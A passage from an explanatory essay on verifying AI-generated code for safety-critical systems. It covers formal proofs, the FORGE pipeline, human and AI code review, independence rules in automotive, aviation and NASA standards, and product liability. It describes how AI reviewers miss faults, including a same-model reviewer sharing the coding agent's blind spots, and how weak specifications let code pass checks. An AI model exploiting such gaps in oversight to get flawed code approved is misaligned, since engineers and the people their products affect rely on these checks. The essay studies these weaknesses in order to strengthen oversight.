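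These calculations also assume that the test conditions match real use. Microsoft's worldwide outage of 12 November 2026 shows what can happen when they don't. *When nobody checks the work* (Roda) reports that Microsoft said AI agents were not involved. The cause was an ordinary bug in a July update for the servers that route traffic to its email service. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update passed its load tests and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

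The bug made parts of a program wait for each other, and the problem was worse on processors with more cores. The load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the bug when they coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination within normal operating limits.

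When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which had the same bug. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Spare servers protect against a broken machine but not against a fault in the software they all run. Recovery was slower because the bug was months old, and Microsoft's normal methods for undoing recent changes could not quickly remove it.

The premature "valid" in the sample engine-speed function could stay hidden in a similar way. Another task might never read it at the wrong moment on a slow test board, but might do so regularly on a faster chip with more cores. The team should therefore run its final tests on the production hardware, under the heaviest load it can arrange and with the timing most likely to expose such faults.

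### Proof and its specification

Formal verification can cover every input, including those nobody thought to test. The engineer first writes the requirement as a mathematical statement. For the speed check, where s is the speed, it could be:

For every s from 0 to 65,535, the function accepts s if and only if 800 ≤ s ≤ 6000.

A proof tool works from the meaning of the code and looks for an input on which the code violates this specification. For the version with `rpm > 800`, it finds s = 800. If the tool shows that no such input exists, it has proved that the function meets the specification. A computer could instead test every value of a single speed, but a proof can also cover functions with too many input combinations to test.

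Proof suits generated code well because a proof tool checks the argument, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the code. But a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. If someone writes 800 < s instead of 800 ≤ s, the tool will approve the function that wrongly rejects 800 and report an error in the correct one. If the same model writes the specification and the code, both may contain the same mistake.

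Omissions in a specification are harder to spot. For example, a specification for overheating might be "if the temperature is above 110, report a fault". When a failed sensor delivers "not a number", the comparison with 110 is false, so the specification does not require a fault report. A function that treats the failed sensor as a cool engine can still be proved to meet the specification. A proof also gives no protection against the frozen speed sensor, because it covers only the reading the function receives. A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly, and usually that no other task changes the data while the function is running.

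Some specifications are so weak that any function satisfies them. For example, a function that checks speeds can satisfy "the function returns valid or invalid" even if it rejects every speed. A tool will prove this instantly, so when code is described as "verified", a team should check which specification it was proved to meet.

### Models that write proved code

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite two benchmarks from 2025 on which models did poorly. In CLEVER, models solved only about one of 161 problems from start to finish in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. In DafnyComp, their success fell by 92% when a proof had to connect several functions. Models have become much better at proofs since then, so neither figure shows how well current models would do.

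Wei and colleagues took a different route with their own pipeline, FORGE, in June 2026. The model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes ordinary Java and never has to write a proof. It must keep to a restricted style, similar in spirit to MISRA, so that software can convert the code into a diagram of states and transitions. FORGE then generates input for three verification tools:

- Dafny checks that each transition does what its conditions promise.
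- FDR4 looks for states in which the system gets stuck or loops internally forever.
- Isabelle proves that certain properties hold in every state.

When a tool finds a problem, FORGE translates it into an instruction about the Java code, and the model tries again. A further check rejects specifications that are trivially true. Wei and colleagues added this check because their early templates generated such specifications, which the tools passed without proving anything.

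FORGE was tried on a small ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The generated programs were 221 to 618 lines long.

| Feedback to the model | Runs | Runs that passed all three tools |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt only | 30 | 0 |
| Errors from compiling and converting the code | 15 | 0 |
| The same, plus results from the verification tools | 15 | 15 |

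The successful runs needed two or three attempts. But the first row understates the model's ability. All ten single attempts at the chemical detector failed to compile, which any agent with a compiler could have fixed. All ten at the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word in the verification tools, which is not a fault in the robot's behaviour. The second row is a fairer comparison, and it shows that compiling the code was not enough to pass the tools' checks.

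A pass in FORGE also does not prove that the Java code is correct. The tools check a model extracted from the code, and Wei and colleagues have not proved that the extraction preserves the code's meaning. They describe the results as evidence for an engineer to review, and say that certification would also need tool qualification and independent checks. All three examples are controllers of the kind FORGE was designed for, and FORGE does not yet handle C, which companies use for much of their embedded software.

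The greatest weakness is in the specification, because FORGE generates the conditions for Dafny from the Java code itself. If the model wrote a wrong limit in the code, such as `rpm > 800`, the same limit would probably appear in the condition, and the proof would succeed. FORGE does check that every requirement has some corresponding code, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this finds missing code, not incorrect code. The pipeline is therefore better at finding a controller that gets stuck than one that uses the wrong number.

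For the engine-speed function, one engineer should write the specification directly from the requirement, and a second should check it against the requirement. This is a good use of the reviewer's time because the specification is one line long, while the function is about thirty. The tests at 799, 800, 6000 and 6001 are still worth running after the proof. They take almost no time, run on the real hardware, and can expose a mistake in the specification that the proof would not reveal.

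## What human reviewers catch and miss

Static analysis, tests and proofs compare code with written rules or requirements. A human reviewer can also notice what is missing, such as code to handle a frozen speed sensor. NASA recommends peer review or inspection for all safety-related software components. But reviewers miss many faults even in code their colleagues wrote, and a model gives them far more code to read.

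### How many defects reviewers find

In a formal inspection, several people read the same code separately and then go through it together. In older research, inspections found about 57% of defects on average. A second inspection with the same success rate would leave about 18% of the original defects if it missed defects independently of the first, but more would probably remain because some defects are hard for everyone to find.

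Reading speed seems to affect how many defects reviewers find, but the evidence is weaker than the usual advice suggests. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, collected data from 2,529 NASA inspections of requirements, designs, code and other documents. Inspections within NASA's recommended range of pages per hour found 13.8 defects on average, compared with 6.5 for those outside it. Most of that difference came from inspections before 1995. In later inspections the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inspections within the range also took more effort per defect found.

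In a large case study described by the trade site CMCrossroads, reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when they looked at more than 200 lines at once. Large changes may contain more routine code with fewer defects to find, which could explain some of the drop. The advice to review at most 200 to 400 lines at a time still seems sensible, since it takes little effort to follow.

### What changes when a model wrote the code

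*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people read code differently when they think a model wrote it. The researchers gave 32 practitioners from 20 organisations four short Python files and tracked their eye movements. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled with a prompt and the name of a fictional AI tool. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled code, but their eye movements didn't show that they read it more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not measure how many the participants found, so the extra time isn't evidence of better detection.

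Reviewers may be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human review comments per thousand lines have fallen by about half since early 2024 in the open-source AI research and development projects it examined. The rate also fell for changes with no trace of AI use. Some of those changes may contain unmarked AI-written code, and cleaner code could also attract fewer comments, so the figures are only suggestive.

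People also tend to rely on a machine's answer and look less hard for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested this with 29 developers. Those who started from a review written by ChatGPT mostly commented on the places it had flagged, while those who started without one varied widely in where they looked. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) calls such a starting point counterproductive because reviewers overlook problems elsewhere. Today's models write better reviews, but reviewers who check only the places a model flags will still overlook problems in the rest of the code.

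Fluent code makes wrong assumptions harder for reviewers to catch. People often write clumsy code where they are unsure, and experienced reviewers slow down there, but a model can write a wrong assumption as smoothly as a right one. One of the faults planted in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) was in a function that decides when an aircraft needs maintenance. The function waited until both flight hours and flight cycles had reached their limits, although reaching either limit should trigger maintenance. The code reads naturally, but an aircraft on short routes could pass its cycle limit long before its hour limit and keep flying. A reviewer can see the fault only if they know the rule or have it in front of them.

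Generated code can also leave a team without anyone who understands it. A programmer who writes the engine-speed check has to decide what to do about a failed temperature sensor, and may remember the reason years later. An engineer who approves a generated version may never have considered the question. *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (InfoQ, 2026) describes a survey of 300 engineering leaders that Undo, which sells debugging software, commissioned from the research firm Coleman Parkes. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the leaders estimated 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it. The leaders can only guess at this figure, and Undo benefits if it is high.

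### How much code a team can inspect

The University of Washington course slide *Inspection rate* gives rates of 125 statements an hour for individual preparation and 90 to 125 for the joint review. At these rates, and with an hour's overview, 500 statements take each person about nine to ten and a half hours, so the slide's total of 40 person-hours fits a team of four.

Suppose a coding agent drafts 50 functions a day, each about 30 lines long like the engine-speed check. That makes 1,500 lines a day, treating lines and statements as the same. If eight engineers each spend five hours a day on inspection, they have 40 person-hours and can inspect 500 lines. After 20 working days, 20,000 lines have not been inspected.

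A common industry guideline for a lone reviewer is about 200 lines an hour. The table compares both methods with a mixed approach, in which a fifth of the code is ASIL D and gets a formal inspection.

| Method | Person-hours for 1,500 lines | Most lines the team can handle in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Formal inspection of everything | 120 | 500 |
| Formal inspection of ASIL D code, one reader for the rest | 30 | 2,000 |
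| One reader for everything | 7.5 | 8,000 |

The team can generate less code, hire more reviewers or inspect some code less thoroughly. The mixed approach fits the available time only because most of the code is less critical. If all 1,500 lines were ASIL D, the team would have to cut the agent's output to a third.

Human review failed to keep up with proposed code changes at one software company. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked the developers to double the number of changes they merged. Proposed changes eventually reached 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

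| Share of proposed changes | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet. The company sells online customer-support software, where engineers can usually repair a fault after a customer reports it, but a fault in a car's software might go unnoticed until it causes an accident.

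### The dispute over reading generated code

Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming book *Clean Code*, proposed a more radical answer to the shortage of reviewers. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes his post of 23 July 2026, which described a strategy "to not read any of the code written by my agents". Martin saw this as the only way to benefit from their productivity. He instead required the agents to satisfy many automated constraints, including unit tests, tests written in near-ordinary language, quality metrics and mutation testing. He later drew back from part of this approach.

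Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but then accepted that reading had never been foolproof either, and that a process run entirely by language models only has to be better than the human one. Seemann sees no inherent barrier to that but doesn't think it has happened yet. Seemann's remaining objection is about liability, illustrated by an imagined trial in which a developer blames the model for a bug. The judge replies that a court can't imprison a language model but can sentence the person who signed off on the release.

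Majors (2026), in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, expects automated validation to improve fast but does not recommend dropping code review now. Many engineers believed through most of 2025 that AI-written code would stay poor, and Majors argues that newer models proved them wrong by the end of the year. Doubts about automated checking could turn out to be just as mistaken. Majors also notes that people are bad at spotting small details and grow used to repetition, which fits the evidence on reviewers.

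Majors comes from the reliability side of the industry, where engineers learn how software behaves by watching it in use. That works when they can reverse a bad change within minutes. The developers of a brake controller need good evidence before release, because a fault could injure someone and an update can't undo that. If the code and its tests share a misreading of the requirements, unit tests and mutation testing won't catch it.

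Reading the code gives the team another chance to find the misreading, though they may still miss it, and a reader may also notice a missing requirement. People should therefore keep reading safety-critical code, and the automated constraints should run first so that reviewers don't spend time on faults a tool can find. Martin's original strategy may be reasonable for an internal report generator whose errors are easy to reverse.

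### Review by a second model

A model can review code cheaply and far faster than people can. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that coding agents had written for Django, a public Python project. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stricter tests and checks showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the whole project and run their own tests. A review by the largest model, Opus, cost about nine cents on average.

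| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The researchers preregistered only the Opus part, fixing its plan in advance. The labels are also open to dispute. For 32 of the 55 changes labeled wrong, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. Without those 32, the data no longer supported the benefit of higher effort.

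False alarms were much rarer. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. If one change in six is wrong before review, and a reviewer accepts 45% of wrong changes and rejects 9% of correct ones, about one in eleven of the accepted changes would still be wrong. Such a reviewer is useful as an extra check but far too weak to be the only one.

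AI reviewers also struggle with rules that are not visible in the code. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, detection rates for the planted faults ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the fault required. One function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known values. In all five runs of one experiment, the AI reviewer raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the implementation correct. Such a review looks careful, which could make a human reader more likely to trust it.

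OpenAI uses an AI reviewer to check every proposed change to its internal code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer found a smaller share of known bugs in code from OpenAI's coding agent than in human-written code. The agent and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so the reviewer may have missed bugs for the same reasons the agent introduced them, though the bugs in the agent's code may also have been harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

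They also chose to miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy tool. Their rule is that a comment should be worth more than it costs:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 15 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. If a real bug would lose the team four hours, a comment is worth making if it has at least a 12% chance of being correct. If the bug would lose them 400 hours, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. A safety-critical team should therefore tune its reviewer to report more, up to the point where people stop reading the comments properly.

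OpenAI's December 2025 account calls the reviewer a support tool and doesn't mention blocking changes. Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), a summary of a news story from The New Stack, reports that an automated security review can now block a change without human intervention. GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026) describes findings that are only informational. Cloudflare lets its reviewer withhold approval, but only for violations of written rules that the company has chosen to enforce. Those violations accounted for almost 16,000 of about 230,000 findings.

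Letting an AI reviewer block a change is much safer than letting it approve one. A reviewer that can only block adds a check, and its mistakes mainly cause delays. If its approval replaces a person's, there is one fewer check to catch the faults it misses before they reach the product.

A second model does not necessarily reduce people's work either. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects reviewed about 10% more proposed changes after adopting GitHub's Copilot reviewer, and about 14% more comments on each.

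### The reported approval rule at Amazon

Companies can also have their most experienced engineers review AI-assisted changes. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that, after several outages on its shopping site, Amazon was requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. The report drew on an internal email obtained by the Financial Times.

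Amazon replied that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Other reports suggest that managers were more worried than this reply implies. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The Financial Times also saw an early version of a meeting document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the outages, but someone later removed that reference. Amazon may well have tightened some controls, but its denial means the sign-off rule is not an established example for other companies to follow.

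The wiki incident looks like automation bias, and a rule about reviewing code might not have prevented it, because the mistake was in advice that an engineer acted on. Senior engineers also have limited time to approve code. If two of the eight engineers in the earlier example are senior, reading 1,500 lines at 200 lines an hour would take 7.5 of their 10 daily review hours.

### A workable review procedure

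Each change should be small, preferably one function and fewer than 200 lines. The agent can easily split its work this way if asked. The team should also limit the agent's daily output to what the reviewers can read, so that they don't rush to clear a growing queue.

The reviewer must not be the person who prompted the model, and should see the approved requirement beside the code. In the eye-tracking experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review, some as a requirement to check against and others as background. Relying on the prompt is risky in a real project, because it may already contain the misreading that led to the fault. For the engine-speed check, the screen should show the exact text of ENG-112 and ENG-115.

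Reviewers should write down their own findings before they open any AI review, and can then use it to check for anything they missed. This takes longer than starting from the AI's comments, but it keeps those comments from determining where reviewers look.

Approval should require a written reason that refers to the code, because "looks good" could apply to any change. A useful reason for the engine-speed check might read: "The function accepts both 800 and 6000, as ENG-112 requires. It checks temperature even after a speed fault, treats 'not a number' as a sensor failure, and writes the result once, at the end." A reviewer who has not understood the function will find this hard to write, and the next engineer to change the function can read the explanation. The reviewer has to write the reason without the model's help, because otherwise it is very weak evidence that the reviewer understood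 the code.

The team can measure what share of faults its reviewers catch by planting faults in some of the changes they receive. The failed drafts in the audit log are a good source because they contain mistakes the model has made. Reviewers should know that the team plants faults, but not when. The merge system must block every planted fault, even if a reviewer approves it.

A test with few planted faults gives only a rough estimate of reviewers' catch rate. If they catch 24 out of 30, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%. Small samples also make it hard to compare two reviewers or methods. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared AI review methods on only eight cases and could not establish a difference. For a significant result with the test it used, two methods had to disagree on at least six of those cases, with every disagreement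 favouring the same method.

The team should combine the results from planted faults over several months and use them to adjust the workload rather than to rank individual reviewers. If reviewers catch fewer planted faults in weeks when the agent submits more code, the daily limit is too high.

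## Who is responsible for checking

Someone has to set the daily limit on generated code and keep to it when a deadline approaches. If the engineer who prompts the agent also sets the limit, the limit will probably rise. For every check, the developer organisation should decide in advance who does it, who confirms that it was done and was good enough, and who is responsible for any harm if the check fails.

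Responsibility for the engine-speed function could be split among three parties. A reviewer reads the code, an assessor from another department examines the record of that review, and the company that sells the car compensates people injured in a crash. In NASA's terms, assurance staff "ensure" something when they carry out the activity themselves and "assure" it when they make certain that others have.

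A model can carry out a check, but it can't be held accountable for harm, as Seemann's imagined trial illustrates. NASA's standard defines a software developer as "a person or thing that develops software", which arguably includes a coding agent. But the standard makes the project manager responsible and accountable for the safe conduct of the project.

### What each party can see and check

| Party | What it can see | What it can check | Its interest |
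|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Requirement, prompt, code and test results | Whether the code meets the requirement | Good code, but also finishing on time |
| Safety manager | Hazard analysis, plans and records of all checks | Whether the team did the planned checks and left any gaps | A sound safety case, but also the employer's sales |
| Independent verification team | Whatever the project hands over | Requirements, code and tests, by its own methods | Finding faults, if the project doesn't control its budget |
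| Model provider | Model versions, training and fault reports from many customers | How the model behaves on general tasks | Selling the model and protecting its reputation |
| Outside assessor or regulator | The submitted records, and more on request | Whether the evidence supports the safety claim | Public safety, though an assessor may also want to be hired again |
| Operator, such as a driver, airline or hospital | The product's behaviour in use | Whether it works in real conditions | Safety, and keeping the product in service |

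No party has all the information needed to check the code. A driver may notice that the engine loses power at idle but can't trace this to one comparison in a thirty-line function. The model provider doesn't know the requirement, the hardware or the hazards, so it can't tell whether a given function is safe.

However, only the provider can compare reports from many customers. Suppose a model version makes a certain dangerous mistake in one of every 2,000 functions. A developer organisation that generates 300 functions has a 14% chance of getting at least one example. Customers who together generate a million functions will get about 500.

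### Independence rules in cars, aircraft and spacecraft

ISO 26262 sets independence rules for "confirmation measures", which check whether a project has followed the standard and achieved safety. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a trade article from a series on electronic parking brakes, explains how these measures differ. A confirmation review examines an important document, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case. An audit examines whether the team followed its processes. A functional safety assessment also judges whether the safety measures are suitable and effective.

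| Level | Who must carry out the measure |
|---|---|
| I0 | The standard recommends the measure but does not require it. Anyone who carries it out must not be the author |
| I1 | Someone other than the author |
| I2 | Someone from another team, who does not report to the same direct superior |
| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product |

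For the audit and the assessment, the standard sets the independence level at I0 for ASIL B, I2 for ASIL C and I3 for ASIL D. The assessor of the engine-speed function may therefore work for the same company as its developers, but not in their department. These levels apply to the people who confirm the work. An I3 assessor might never read the function, and would then have to rely on the people who did.

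In aviation, DO-178C attaches independence to individual objectives.

| Software level | All objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 |

Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, publishes different counts: 33, 21, 8 and 5. The difference is three at every level, and may come from how each source counted the standard's three objectives on liaison with the certification authority.

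At Levels C and D, only quality assurance has to be independent, so the author of Level C code may in principle verify it. This rule is weak for generated code, because an engineer who has already accepted a model's draft is unlikely to find a misreading in it. A team that uses a model at Level C would be better off applying the Level B rule.

LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a tool vendor's paper, summarises how the industry's companion document, DO-248C, interprets independence. The verifier must be a tool or someone other than the developer, but need not work for a different company or report to a different manager. The person who writes the code must not write the tests for low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from directly. The same person may write tests for high-level requirements, because several people usually work those out together.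 This reason doesn't apply to a model, which receives the requirements only after people have worked them out.

NASA has stricter rules for independent verification and validation (IV&V), which it defines by three kinds of independence:

- Technical independence means that the people doing the analysis did not help develop the system.
- Managerial independence means that they belong to another organisation, choose what to examine and how, and report their findings without needing the developers' approval.
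- Financial independence means that a group outside the development organisation controls the budget.

The aviation rule mainly protects against a shared misreading, while NASA's also protects against pressure. NASA accepts that an IV&V team can't examine everything and lets it focus on the greatest risks. But the team must independently test every software requirement that traces to a hazardous event, its cause or its mitigation. NASA's rule also covers automatically generated code.

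### Can a second model count as independent?

According to LDRA, the aviation rule is meant to stop a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. DO-248C allows a different tool as well as a different person, so a team might argue that a second model satisfies the rule. A second run of the same model doesn't achieve the rule's purpose, because it may repeat the misinterpretation. A model from another provider is a better check, but Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by different language models still share some failures.

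LDRA also writes that a tool can replace a human verifier only if its evaluation is equivalent and the team has properly qualified it. Nobody has a practical way to qualify a hosted language model. The rules for cars and spacecraft are even harder to satisfy with a model, because they refer to people, departments and budgets. The team that wants to release the code also writes the second model's prompt, and can switch the model off if it flags too many problems.

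An engineer who prompts a model to write code might claim to be an independent reviewer of that code, since the model was the author. The developer organisation should treat this engineer as the author, because an engineer who misread the requirements when writing the prompt would probably miss the resulting error in review.

| Who checks the generated function | Does it count as independent? |
|---|---|
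| The same model in a second run | No |
| Another provider's model, prompted by the same engineer | No, but it is a useful extra check |
| The engineer who prompted the model | No |
| An engineer from another team, who works from the requirement and uses a second model as an aid | Yes, if the engineer examines the code and signs the result |

### Should the developer organisation carry all of it?

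Under existing practice, the developer organisation is responsible for all the checking. In aviation, EASA puts this duty on the applicant. The strongest reason for this arrangement is that only the developer organisation has the requirements, the hazard analysis and the hardware together. Making one party responsible also prevents each company from assuming that the other has checked. Teams already work this way with open-source compilers, which often have no supplier to share the blame.

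The weakness of this view is that the developer organisation lacks some of the information it needs for checking. It may not know that a hosted model has changed, or that another customer has found a dangerous pattern of errors.

Some engineers want the model provider to share responsibility for checking by disclosing the model's versions, known faults and test results. Suppliers of safety-related compilers already publish known faults with workarounds. Disclosure takes the provider little work compared with what it saves thousands of customers. If the provider of the fictional model M-2026-09 had published the model's faults with boundary values within a week, every customer could have searched their logs a year earlier.

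Providers have some reasonable objections. A compiler fault is usually a definite error that anyone can reproduce, while a model's fault may be a tendency that depends on the prompt. Attackers could exploit some entries in a public list of faults, and lawyers could use others against the provider. Customers might also treat good test results as permission to check less, although the provider did not test their kind of code.

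These are good reasons to disclose some faults only to customers, and to state how often an error occurred and on which tasks, but they don't justify withholding information about versions. Announcing changes and keeping a fixed version available seems to be the cheapest improvement providers could make. Even with full disclosure, the developer organisation would still be responsible for checking the product, because the provider wouldn't know what the product has to do.

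A third view is that regulators should check more themselves. They don't profit from a sale, and they can refuse approval. How much they check now varies. Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles, for example, while European authorities approve a vehicle type before sale.

Regulators can't read every line of code. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 5,000 hours, or roughly three working years, to read a million lines once. So regulators have to choose what to examine and delegate the rest.

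### What the Boeing 737 MAX inquiries found

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers make certification findings on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of wrong readings from a single sensor.

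In its final report of September 2020, the House transportation committee criticised the conflict of interest in this arrangement. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees with delegated duties perceived undue pressure. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in June 2020 that key FAA certification engineers did not know Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation authorities had already found in October 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about what MCAS did.

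Some inquiries blamed delegation itself, but a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and recommended improving it.

The MCAS case supports more checking of design assumptions by regulators, but not more reading of code. MCAS largely did what its requirements specified, so a regulator who compared the code with them would probably have approved it. The danger came from relying on one sensor at a time and assuming that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. A regulator who questioned those assumptions might not have approved it.

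In December 2020, Congress restricted the FAA's power to delegate decisions about critical design features before the agency has reviewed the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. Congress also strengthened protection for employees who do the delegated work against interference from their managers.

A regulator assessing generated code should examine which functions a model may write, how engineers settled unclear requirements, and how many planted faults the reviewers caught. It should also be able to speak to reviewers without their managers present. If a team raises the model's daily output after approval, the team should tell the regulator, because the evidence the regulator accepted may no longer describe how the team works.

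### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets injured people claim compensation for a defective product without proving negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected by one day in May 2026. What counts is normally when each individual product is placed on the market, so a car designed in 2024 but first sold in January 2027 is covered.

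Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog, reported in August that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December. If a country is late, its old law stays in force, but its courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

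Suppose a supplier builds an engine controller, a car maker installs it, and the controller's speed check wrongly rejects 800 rpm. The engine loses power on a motorway, and the driver is injured. The car maker is liable for the car, including its components, and the supplier is liable for the defective controller. The driver can claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other.

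Under the directive, neither company can reduce the driver's claim by showing that a model provider's mistake contributed to the accident, because a third party's act or omission does not lower the manufacturer's liability. A contract cannot limit the claim either.

As a component maker, the supplier is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from the product maker's instructions. If the car maker supplied the diagram in which the temperature check runs only after a valid speed, the supplier could use this defence for an overheating accident. It could not use the defence for the mistake at 800, because the requirement was correct.

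It is much less clear whether the driver could claim from the model provider. The directive treats software as a product, and its recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, include software supplied as a cloud service. But a component must be integrated into the product or connected with it, and the coding model stays outside the car. The generated code ends up in the car, but the recitals classify "mere source code" as information, which product liability does not cover.

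A lawyer might instead argue that the coding model is a defective product. The driver would then have to show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this caused the injury even though engineers had reviewed and tested the code. No court can yet have ruled on this under the new directive, so a developer organisation should plan as if it will have to pay the compensation.

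The new rules also make records more important. If the driver presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its audit log. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Courts can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, as long as the driver shows that a defect is likely.

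A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would not cover the mistake at 800, because a single test would have revealed it, even if the team did not know that its model made such errors. Some countries may not offer the defence. Inside Privacy reports that Finland's draft law leaves it out.

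A manufacturer is also liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates, or from a lack of necessary safety updates, while it still controls the software. If a team learns a year after release that a model version mishandled boundary values, it has to find the affected functions and correct them.

Small software subcontractors may also deliver model-written code. If a product maker agreed by contract not to seek repayment from such a company, the directive makes that agreement binding. Inside Privacy reports that the German and Slovak drafts omitted this rule, and that Germany considered it unnecessary under existing contract law.

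The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault by AI providers, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes a discussion with a member of the European Parliament about the gaps this left. Lawmakers were divided in October over bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

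### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties before any harm occurs and leaves compensation to other laws. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and a coding tool probably isn't one, for the same reasons that the Act's logging rules probably don't apply to it. Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, but they have until 2 August 2027 to meet them for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

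One of these duties is to give technical documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. A company that builds a coding assistant on such a model, even for its own engineers, could therefore be entitled to this documentation. A company that only subscribes to a finished assistant is normally a user and has to rely on its contract for such information.

The documentation would help only a little with checking. The Act's list covers the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and training data, but not error rates for embedded C or known coding faults.

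### Medical device makers in the United States

In the United States, the FDA's quality system rules make medical device manufacturers responsible for verifying and validating their designs. Since 2 February 2026, these rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. A manufacturer remains responsible for work it outsources and must control its suppliers in proportion to the risk. Where applicable, it needs a written agreement that the supplier will notify it of relevant changes in advance. A manufacturer that uses a hosted model would be wise to ask the provider for the same agreement.

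The previous rules required every design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485 calls for specialists but doesn't explicitly require them to be independent. Manufacturers that use generated code should still include an independent reviewer.

*How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that works on FDA clearances, argues that compliance depends on the evidence around the code, whoever wrote it. It says that the FDA never sees the code, only the documentation, risk file and verification evidence. "Never" may be too strong, because the FDA can ask for more. But if reviewers normally see only the evidence, the manufacturer has to make sure that the evidence describes the code in the device.

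After release, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to report to FDA when it learns that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or five working days in some urgent cases. Hospitals, as operators of the devices, must also report deaths and serious injuries within 10 working days, so they have a formal role in finding faults that earlier checks missed.

Patients can't always enforce these duties in court. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that passed the FDA's strictest form of review.

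### What providers' terms allow

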